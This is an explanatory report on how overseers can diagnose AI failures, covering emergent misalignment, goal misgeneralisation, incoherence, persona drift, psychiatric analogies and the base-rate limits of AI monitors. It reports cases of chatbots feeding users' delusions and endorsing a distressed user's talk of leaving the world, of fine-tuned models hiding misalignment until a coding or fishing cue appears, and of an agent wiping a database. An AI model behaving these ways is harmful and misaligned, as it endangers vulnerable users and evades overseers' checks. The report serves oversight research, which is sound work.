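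Emergent misalignment falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation because the training itself taught or rewarded something bad. But it raises the same diagnostic problem, because the model may misbehave in new settings with its abilities intact. Overseers need to check whether they are intact. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly released models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately from ability. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Six of the eight models lost less than two points or none, so incompetence can't explain all the misbehaviour.

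The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. (Personas can also shift during a long conversation, but this change comes from training.) Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Adding the pattern to the normal model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to similar patterns in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

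There is also evidence that the tendency exists before a model is trained on bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Nadaf found a persona pattern in a model before fine-tuning and blocked it throughout training, which cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. However, this result comes from a single model of modest size. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate what makes the misbehaviour spread. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved because supporters of each explanation have used different models and data.

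### Incoherence

Everyday AI errors often look less purposeful than this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models will fail mostly by pursuing the wrong thing consistently or mostly by behaving erratically. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, where every error is the same, to 1, where the errors have no consistent direction.

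Suppose the correct answer is 0. System A always answers +3. Its average is 3, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. System B answers +3 or −3 with equal probability. Its average is 0, so it has no bias, but every answer is 3 away from the average, so its variance is 9. Both systems have a mean squared error of 9, but A's incoherence is 0 and B's is 1.

A single answer of +3 could have come from either system, but the overseer can tell them apart by repeating the question. The two systems need different repairs. Subtracting 3 from every answer fixes A completely but doubles B's mean squared error to 18, because B then answers 0 or −6. Averaging nine independent answers leaves A's error unchanged but cuts B's expected squared error from 9 to 1.

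Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this calculation to multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. In Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

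The results on model size are mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. When the researchers trained small networks on a toy task, imitating a procedure for finding a minimum, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

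One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that incoherence is variance as a proportion of squared bias plus variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though its answers vary less.

The researchers needed tasks with clear correct answers to measure bias, and they believe the training objectives for those tasks were close to what the designers wanted. They accept that bias could dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. Reward hacking involves a badly specified objective, so the experiments provide little evidence about how it will develop. The models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now in use.

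Another problem is that occasional misbehaviour counts as mostly variance even when it is always of the same kind. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer to a question 20% of the time. If a malicious answer scores 1 and an acceptable one scores 0, with 0 as the target, the average is 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.04, the variance is 0.16 and the incoherence is 80%. Any misbehaviour that occurs less than half the time is mostly incoherent by this calculation. An overseer would want to know that all the bad answers were malicious, but the incoherence figure alone doesn't show this.

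### Telling the four apart

| Failure | Repetition | Rewording | Added incentives | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the machinery | Comes and goes, or persists while requests reach the same faulty server | No consistent effect | No effect | Changes with the hardware or software that runs the model |
| Lack of ability | Usually fails, though the wrong answers may differ | Little effect, unless the new wording supplies missing information | Little effect | Fails wherever the task needs the missing ability |
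| Incoherence | Errors differ from run to run | Errors change without a pattern | No reliable effect | Errors are more scattered on long, hard tasks |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Serves the same wrong goal each time | Same goal, unless the wording changes a cue the model relies on | Can bring out the intended behaviour, because the ability is there | Works well until the learned goal and the intended one diverge |

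The predictions about incentives are the least well supported, because they follow from Shah and colleagues' definition of ability, not from experiments that compared the four failures. An incentive can also mislead the overseer, since a model may respond to a promised reward by finding a new way to cheat.

Real cases can combine several failures. A model with a wrong goal may also be bad at pursuing it, and a server fault may interrupt the model as well. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6's deletion of folders to a mistake in handling one setting. That explanation would fit incoherence if the model usually did the same task well, and a lack of ability if it usually did the task badly. An overseer couldn't tell which from one deletion and would have to rerun the task many times in a sandbox.

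### Whether incoherent failure is safer

Some harms require many steps toward the same end, which an incoherent system is unlikely to carry out. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use all its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. In the sphere game, for example, the agent got a heavily negative score by following the misleading bot, whereas acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

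But accidents can be serious. System B is right on average, but if its answers are errors in a drug dose, one patient gets too much and the next too little. Those harms don't cancel out. Averaging works only if someone can collect several answers before acting on any of them. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for agents, whose actions often can't be undone. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database did so with one call. Rare accidents also add up. If an agent does something disastrous in one session out of 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent sessions is about 63%.

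A competent wrong goal can also be fairly harmless, as when Gopher asked what 6 was. Incoherent failure is safer only when the harm would take sustained effort rather than a single action. It is also easier to guard against, because random mistakes aren't aimed at getting around a backup or an approval filter.

### Why a competent wrong goal is harder to see

An overseer can measure how much a system's answers vary without knowing the right answer. This reveals the fault in System B, whose answers contradict one another. System A's answers agree perfectly, so it looks more reliable than B unless someone knows that the answer should be 0.

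A system with a wrong goal also behaves normally most of the time. In the training levels, a CoinRun agent that runs to the right looks the same as one that pursues the coin. Its record contains no errors, and the baseline for its normal behaviour already reflects the wrong goal.

Emergent misalignment can be hidden in a similar way. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training on about 200 harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data, for instance when they were told to format the answer as Python code. When the team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers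 to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when coding-style instructions were added.

The cue can be something that testers are unlikely to think of. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Someone who had seen the training data could have guessed that fish were worth testing, but an outside evaluator who saw only the model's answers would have had little reason to try.

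## Psychosis-like drift and the psychiatric analogy

A model's behaviour can change within a single conversation while its weights stay the same. A session may open with polite replies and end, a hundred messages later, with repeated claims that the model has a body or that the user has discovered a new form of life. Several researchers have compared such behaviour to mental illness and proposed diagnoses for AI systems, and one catalogue lists 32.

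### What an overseer would see

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour, within one long session or across versions. Drift within a session is psychosis-like if it shows one or more of these signs:

- False beliefs that survive correction. The model keeps asserting something untrue, and acting on it, after someone has given it good evidence to the contrary. "Belief" here means only a claim that the model keeps making and acting on.
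- Loss of a stable self-description. The model's account of what it is and what it can do changes as the session goes on.
- Self-reinforcing loops. The model's replies become more extreme or more repetitive because each one builds on the last.

Suppose a travel assistant tells a user that a museum opens on Mondays, and the user pastes in the museum's website, which shows that it is closed. If the assistant apologises, it has made an ordinary factual error. The overseer has a different problem if the assistant replies that it phoned the museum this morning, books a taxi for Monday anyway and starts describing the receptionist's voice.

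A loop can form because a language model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. The invented phone call is now part of that conversation, and a text that contains one phone call to a museum may well continue with another.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A model that describes itself as a pirate may be doing what the user asked, and a model that refuses a correction may be right. A useful check is to present the same evidence to the same model in a new conversation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) calls a change "in-context" if it disappears in a new conversation, and "lasting" if it persists because it is stored in the weights. Emergent misalignment is lasting, whereas drift within a session normally isn't. However, some agents keep a memory file that they read at every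 start, and if whatever caused the drift is recorded there, restarting the agent won't remove it.

The press uses "AI psychosis" to refer to delusions in people who talk to chatbots, not to drift in the chatbots themselves. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes a man named Chail who had the delusion that a chatbot called Sarai was an angel. The chatbot encouraged him when he told it about a planned attack. A chatbot that normally flatters everyone may feed a user's delusion without having drifted, but drift and user delusions can also occur together.

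### Some recorded cases

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes one conversation with both problems. A user wanted to talk with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B about whether it was conscious. The model hedged at first, but the user pushed back and said they felt that something more was happening, and its replies became steadily less guarded. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, the model dismissed the worry and wrote, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

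In another of their conversations, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B first described itself as a program meant to give assistance. The distressed user grew attached to it. The model later claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like this user, and it approved when the user spoke of leaving the world behind.

Lu and colleagues later replayed both conversations with the same user messages while holding part of each model's internal activity within its normal range. This time Qwen did not support the delusion, and Llama suggested contact with other people and recognised the signs of serious distress. A person or another AI model played the users and wrote messages that might cause trouble. The transcripts therefore show that these models can drift badly, but an overseer can't use them to estimate how often this happens with the public.

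A loop can also occur without any strange claims. Watson and Hessami cite reports from April 2023 about Auto-GPT, an early program for running a language model as an agent. When users left it unattended, it repeated redundant tasks and ran up bills without producing results. The reports describe the repetition, but an overseer would still have to find out whether the model or the scaffolding around it was responsible.

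In the best-known case of odd self-description, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine released logs in June 2022 in which the company's model LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. Many stories describe machines with this fear, and a model trained on human writing could produce the sentence for that reason alone.

### Measuring drift from the outside

The simplest way to measure drift is to ask the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. *SPASM* (2026), a project that uses language models to simulate characters in dialogue, does this with questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motives. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The drift at turn *t* is then the cosine distance between the answer at that turn and the first answer:

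drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(angle between the two embeddings)

The drift is 0 if the two answers point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator or a customer could use it. But it registers any change of meaning. An assistant that learns the museum's real opening hours would score as having drifted on a question about them, so the test has to use questions whose answers should stay the same.

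*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations during long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. The drift appeared in the models' answers to questions about their identity and in their writing style. Answers to plain factual questions stayed the same for nearly all the models, so an overseer who checked only facts would have missed the drift.

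The length of a conversation might matter for at least two reasons. First, a model's opening instructions may carry less weight as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suspected this cause. Second, the assistant character may never have been well defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that a model without a human partner settles into whatever manner its training reinforced most.

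The results in *ContextEcho* suggest that length does not fully explain the drift. Long-running agents often compress their history into a summary to save space, but this shortened the text without reliably resetting the drift. A single "anchor" for the intended manner largely reset it. The summary may have carried over the drifted tone.

### Finding a direction in the model's activity

Developers can also look for drift in a model's internal activity. The usual method starts from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers find this direction by subtracting one average from another.

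A simplified example uses a model whose activity consists of only two numbers. Researchers average the activity over answers that flatter the user and get (5, 2). For answers that don't flatter, the average is (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the flattery direction lies along the first number and the second is irrelevant. If a new answer produces the activity (4, 7), its position along the flattery direction is 4, which is closer to the flattering average of 5 than to the other average of 1. Real models have thousands of these numbers at each layer, but the subtraction is the same.

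Once researchers have the direction, they can monitor it during a conversation. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting it, as Wang and colleagues did with the "toxic persona". If adding the direction produces flattery, then the direction helps cause flattery and doesn't merely accompany it.

Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B then each answered 240 questions under each instruction. Another model discarded answers that weren't sufficiently in character. The researchers averaged each model's activity for each role and for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the average for the normal assistant minus the average for all the fully played roles.

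The researchers had some reason to think their finding was real. They calculated the main way in which the roles differed, using no information about assistants, and got nearly the same arrangement of roles in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The normal assistant was almost at the edge of this scale, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine ways in which the roles differed.

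Steering also changed the models' personas, as expected. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally identified itself as a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it gave its name as C-17, who prayed to the god of the code. Extreme steering also tended to produce mystical and theatrical prose in the other two models.

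### What moved the models along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether models drift along the axis without any steering. They had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing sessions but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whichever AI played the user.

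Lu and colleagues therefore found coding safe, but *ContextEcho* did not. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *ContextEcho* followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps, tested different models, and measured what the models wrote instead of their internal activity. An overseer of coding agents should probably give more weight to the longer sessions, which are closer to how people use such agents.

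The model moved away from the assistant end of the axis when users demanded that it reflect on itself, made emotional disclosures, asked for an account of its experiences, or requested some kinds of creative writing. Practical questions moved it back. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and less on where the model was already.

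The drift looks rather unlike psychosis because it can reverse when the user changes the subject. In one test, the user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions about how a hobby investor might do research, and the model gradually returned to the assistant end. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the replays. A doctor would not expect to end a patient's delusion by changing the subject. If there is a loop in these conversations, part of it runs through the user, whose next message depends on the model's last reply.

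A model's position on the axis is more useful for warning that something may be wrong than for identifying what is wrong. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models 2,750 different openings and followed each with harmful questions. The further an opening had moved a model from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The character a model adopts also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A model writing a good ghost story on request will also be far from the assistant end, even though it is working properly.

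The intervention that Lu and colleagues used in the replays is called activation capping. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the rule is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If *v* has length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position on the axis. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and the position becomes 5. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four standard tests.

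That is good evidence that position on the axis contributes to the bad behaviour rather than just correlating with it. But none of the three models was among the most capable even when the paper appeared, and none used a chain of thought. Lu and colleagues also accept that some parts of the assistant character may not lie along a straight line.

### The psychiatric proposals

Well before chatbots were common, *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* (Atkinson, 2015) proposed a psychopathology of machines. Atkinson began with fictional computers that run amok, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked which of their failures could really happen. Two of the failures he identified resemble psychosis-like drift. In the first, which he calls solipsism, a system distrusts its sensors so much that it puts more confidence in its own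 inferences than in what it observes. In the second, a system can't retract a conclusion when new information shows it to be false.

Atkinson proposed mechanisms that an engineer could check for, but they don't carry over directly to language models because he had in mind systems that store facts and reason from them by explicit rules. He also warned that the analogy with human illness "will stretch only so far".

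Ashrafian (2016), in *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?*, asks whether an AI could literally have a mental illness. He imagines five military robots that stop fighting, and describes three of them. One complains of low energy despite a full battery and considers destroying itself, another avoids anything like combat and asks for a priest, and a third hears commands that nobody gave. Engineers find no fault in any of them. Someone then happens to run a diagnostic system meant for humans, which returns diagnoses of depression, anxiety with post-traumatic stress, and psychosis.

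One objection comes from the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who held that a disease is a malfunction of the body that objective tests can find, and that mental illness is only a metaphor. On his view, the robots are not ill, because they have no structural fault, and they are apparently choosing to behave this way. Ashrafian replies that the engineers' tests may have missed a physical change, or that the robots may have minds, in which case a physical examination is the wrong way to look for a mental disorder.

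The Szaszian objection applies well to drift within a session. The drifting model has the same weights as in every normal session, so an engineer who compared the two would find no damaged part. Lu and colleagues showed that the internal activity differs, but it also differs whenever a model reads a different text. An overseer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an assistant that invents phone calls to museums is failing at its job whether or not "illness" is the right word.

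Ashrafian's position is harder for an overseer to use because he argues that only conscious beings can have a mental illness. An overseer could not diagnose a machine until someone had determined whether it was conscious. Later proposals mostly avoid this problem by using psychiatric terms to describe behaviour.

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, divide diagnosis into detecting anomalous behaviour and then classifying the anomaly. For classification, they wanted an equivalent of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, listing disorders that researchers had verified by experiment. The examiner could question the system, much as a psychiatrist interviews a patient, or inspect its internal state. Treatment would mean retraining the system in controlled conditions or adjusting its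 reward signals, which they compare to therapy and medication respectively.

Watson and Hessami have since supplied the catalogue, though without the experiments. They define a synthetic pathology as a persistent pattern of deviation from normal or intended operation that significantly impairs the system and goes beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. Their 32 dysfunctions fall on seven axes:

| Axis | What fails | An example from the catalogue |
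|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Acquiring and using information | Synthetic Confabulation: plausible falsehoods |
| Cognitive | Coherent reasoning | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: useless repetition |
| Alignment | Following human intent | Parasitic Hyperempathy: comfort before accuracy |
| Ontological | Self-description | Fractured Self-Simulation: an unstable account of itself |
| Tool and Interface | Turning decisions into actions | Covert Capability Concealment: playing dumb |
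| Memetic | Resisting harmful patterns of information | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: a delusion shared with a user |
| Revaluation | Keeping its basic values | Terminal Value Rebinding: goals that quietly change meaning |

Qwen's conversation about the new kind of mind could plausibly fit the diagnoses in four of the seven rows. Watson and Hessami expect such overlaps and call them comorbidity, as psychiatrists do. But holding one aspect of the model's activity in its normal range prevented the whole episode, which suggests that the four diagnoses would describe a single problem.

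### Twelve raters and three labels

Watson and Hessami ran a pilot to test whether people could apply the catalogue consistently. Twelve professional colleagues read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and picked the best diagnosis for each from a list of three. On average, 83.8% of the raters' choices matched the most popular answer. For one pair of self-described experts, Cohen's kappa was 0.70.

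The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the raters' own votes determined which answer was most popular. If all twelve had picked at random among the three labels, the most popular one would still have received about 48% of the votes on average. Actual agreement was well above that baseline.

Kappa does correct for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

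If two people choosing among three labels agree by chance a third of the time, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on 16 of the 20 incidents, or 80%. Three of the twelve raters called themselves experts, which makes three possible pairs, but Watson and Hessami report only one.

The wording of the test is a bigger problem, because a rater with no knowledge of AI could classify some descriptions correctly by matching words. One description ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options is Falsified Introspection, defined on the form as "Lies about its own reasoning process". In another, LaMDA expresses fear of deletion, and one option is Existential Anxiety, defined as fear of being shut down or deleted.

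Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a label names a cause. Two doctors can agree that a patient has a cough without knowing whether the cause is a cold, asthma or lung cancer. Two of the pilot's incidents illustrate this. In 2012 faulty trading code at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The raters had to decide whether the system saw false patterns, had degraded into self-amplifying chaos, or was pursuing the opposite of its goals. They had no option for faulty code. In March 2023 a caching error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The options for that incident included "Cross-Session Context Shunting", which describes what users saw quite well but would not have helped anyone find the bug. The catalogue's definition excludes simple bugs, so neither incident should have been eligible.

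### The defenders' reply

Watson and Hessami have a fair answer to part of this. They present the framework as an analogy, call the pilot preliminary, and intend the labels to describe symptoms and complement methods that look for causes. A shared vocabulary has some value even when the causes are unknown. Ashrafian makes a similar point about human psychiatry, which has made progress in identifying and classifying illnesses but has had more difficulty finding their causes.

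The reply would be stronger if Watson and Hessami claimed less for the catalogue. They include a dysfunction only if it has a plausible and distinct cause specific to AI, and they hope that a diagnosis will guide the repair. For a diagnosis to do that, the labels must sort failures at least roughly by cause, which the pilot didn't test. An overseer could test this by taking many incidents with the same label and checking whether the same repair fixes them.

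A more radical reply is that a disorder may have no hidden cause behind its symptoms. According to the network theory of mental disorders, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom set out in 2017, symptoms cause one another. Guilt leads to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, so the cycle can continue after whatever started it has gone. If the theory is right, a label for the cycle does name a cause of the symptoms.

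*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang, Borsboom and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles in twelve openly released models. The researchers chose twelve symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity, and found a direction in each model's activity for each symptom. Each model then answered 30 questions about the symptoms over 50 rounds. When answering a question, the model saw its answers to the other 29 from the previous round, but not its previous answer to that question. The researchers steered the model towards one symptom for the first 25 rounds and stopped steering it for the last 25.

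Steering a model toward one symptom also activated others, and many of them persisted after the steering ended. Symptoms of depression mostly activated one another, as did symptoms of mania. Instructing the model to answer normally suppressed a single symptom much more easily than several active together, which it suppressed only partly. Larger models followed this instruction better overall, but having several symptoms at once weakened its effect more in larger models than in smaller ones.

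This is much better evidence than agreement among raters, because the researchers changed something and observed what followed. It is less clear whether it shows a disorder inside the model. Nobody is steering the model in round 26, but it is still reading 29 gloomy answers from round 25. The symptoms could persist simply because models write replies that fit the preceding text.

Lee and colleagues consider this explanation and reject it. They argue that if models were only keeping their text coherent, a single symptom should resist correction more than a mixture, because text with a single symptom is more coherent. They found this pattern in most of their models below 4 billion parameters (weights) and the opposite in larger ones. But a text that combines guilt, hopelessness and low self-esteem coherently describes a depressed person, and a larger model should be better at recognising that.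 Lee and colleagues accept that they have not cleanly ruled out every alternative.

### Illness or a familiar story

Schulz and Scheuber's main objection to psychiatric claims about language models is that the models were trained on clinical textbooks, questionnaires and patients' own accounts, so they can continue a story about illness without having anything like the illness. Learned-helplessness experiments on rats don't have this problem, because rats can't learn the behavior from written descriptions of it.

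Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It scored low at first, high after reading an account of a traumatic event, and in between after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber described the procedure to models from three other developers and asked what a person would score. All three predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. GPT-4's scores would therefore look the same whether or not it was in some state resembling anxiety.

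One proposed standard requires three kinds of evidence for a claim that a machine reproduces a human disorder. First, the machine's history must have caused the change, which researchers can check by comparing the machine with an identical copy that lacks that history. Second, a process shared with people must be the only explanation for the change. Third, the change must fit one theory of the human disorder better than its rivals. In an audit of 43 studies, eleven fully met the first requirement and none met all three. No study of a machine trained on text had tested whether the machine was merely extrapolating from that text. Two AI models rated the studies and agreed on the classification of 41. Their agreement doesn't show that the classifications are correct, but each rating had to cite a passage that a reader can check.

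The first two requirements are useful for diagnosis. An overseer can ignore the third, since it concerns what machines can teach psychiatry. To test whether training has made a model paranoid, for example, the overseer can have a copy from before the training read the training examples as ordinary text. If the copy then behaves like the trained model, the overseer can't tell the effect of training from the effect of reading a description.

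The same caution applies to cures. In another experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce sadness or anxiety in several models. A mindfulness exercise then lowered the models' ratings of those emotions, but it also lowered the ratings by more than half in models where no emotion had been induced. If a drifting agent gives calmer answers after a calming message, the overseer has learned only that the message changes the answers, and still has to check whether the agent has stopped acting on its false belief.

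## Which anomalies are informative

A model that handles millions of sessions does something odd every day, such as answering a tax question in verse or taking forty minutes over a five-minute job. Overseers can investigate only a few of these oddities, so they need a way to choose which ones.

An anomaly is an observation that is improbable given a stated baseline. The overseer has to state the baseline because a reply in Thai is an anomaly at a British bank's help desk but not at a Bangkok hotel's. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an anomaly as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. That definition suits engineers who have to keep a service running, but it includes a connection that drops every hour and leaves out an agent that finishes its task by a method nobody has seen before. An overseer looking for unfamiliar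 failures would want to know about that agent, even if its method turns out to be a good one.

### Why strangeness is weak evidence

Suppose a coding agent writes a limerick in a comment, which happens in one normal session in 50,000. That is very strange. But if limericks are just as rare in sessions where the agent has gone wrong, this one says nothing about whether it has. The overseer needs to compare two probabilities:

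likelihood ratio = P(observation if the system has failed) / P(observation if it is working normally)

If the agent writes a limerick in one session in 50,000, whether the session is normal or aberrant, the limerick has a likelihood ratio of 1. If it switches off its own log in one normal session in 50,000 but in one aberrant session in 50, that event has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, even though both events are equally rare in normal sessions.

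The same calculation can compare two kinds of failure. One of Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Suppose a server with such a bug does this in one answer in 100, while a healthy model and a model with a wrong goal each do it in one answer in 100,000. A stray character then favours the server fault over either alternative by 1,000 to 1, but it doesn't help to decide between a healthy model and one with a wrong goal. An expense claim with the wrong total shows that something failed, but it does little to identify the failure, because most kinds could easily have produced it.

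### One alarm in 106

The chance that an alarm reflects a real failure also depends on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are aberrant. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are aberrant, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It flags 95 aberrant sessions and 9,999 normal ones, so only about 1 alarm in 106 is real.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 normal entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of the break-in entries at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. But if it caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in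 1,000 normal entries, only about 2% would be real. When failures are rare, the share of alarms that are real therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

False alarms also affect the people who answer them. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, steel mills and similar plants. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

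Tests of AI monitors usually leave out the base rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, scores monitors by their miss rate, the share of misbehaviour they fail to flag, and their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour they flag. When misbehaviour is rare, a monitor can score very well on both even if nearly all its alarms are false. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system that monitors a company's AI agents, is more informative because it reports how human analysts judged the system's alerts in actual use. They judged 34% to be real problems, 49% to be false alarms, and 17% to be correct but not malicious. The last group came mostly from the company's own security staff testing its defences. These proportions are much better than 1 in 106, at least partly because the most common problem, exposed passwords and keys, isn't rare. Results elsewhere can be far worse. In *Markdown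 Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of whether coding agents respect written rules, a blind human review rejected all 31 of an automatic checker's raw findings.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review the flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. Reviewing flagged cases works well, but the sample is much less useful for rare failures. In the example above, the monitor misses five aberrant sessions among about 990,000 unflagged ones. Someone who read 1,000 of those would almost certainly find nothing, even if the monitor were much worse.

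### Adding a second sign

An overseer can do better by combining signs. After the alarm, the odds that a session is aberrant are 95 to 9,999. Suppose a second sign appears in half of all aberrant sessions and 1% of normal ones, so its likelihood ratio is 50. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 4,750 to 9,999, a probability of about 32%.

If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, reading every session the monitor flags would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reading only the sessions with both signs would take about 25 hours but would miss half of the aberrant sessions the monitor flags.

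The multiplication is correct only if the signs are independent among aberrant sessions and among normal ones. But normal sessions that set off the monitor are often more likely than other normal sessions to show the second sign. Suppose the monitor reacts to commands that look like hacking and the second sign is that the agent opened a password file. A security engineer's harmless session may well have both. If a quarter of the monitor's false alarms also show the second sign, about 48 aberrant sessions and 2,500 normal ones have both, and the probability that such a session is aberrant is under 2%, not 32%. If the second sign is an alarm from a copy of the same monitor, it adds no information and the probability stays at 1 in 106.

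Repeated alarms from one monitor may not be independent evidence of a malfunction. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect the moment when an agent gives in to a request to leak information. The probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless actions. If those flags had occurred independently, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did, because the flags clustered in the same episodes. Three flags in one session may therefore mean only that something about the session keeps setting off the probe.

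A monitor is also more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer session. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate at each step will flag about 40% of normal 50-step sessions if its errors are independent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false-alarm risk as the probability of at least one alarm anywhere in a safe sequence.

### Keeping a baseline

The simplest numerical baseline is the average of the normal values and their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The overseer expresses each new value as a number of standard deviations from the average. For an agent that processes documents, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) compares either each document with the others in the same run or each run with all the other runs. A fault that spoils every document in a run won't show up in the comparison between documents, since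 they are all equally bad, but the run should stand out from other runs. A fault that has been present in every run from the start won't show up in either comparison.

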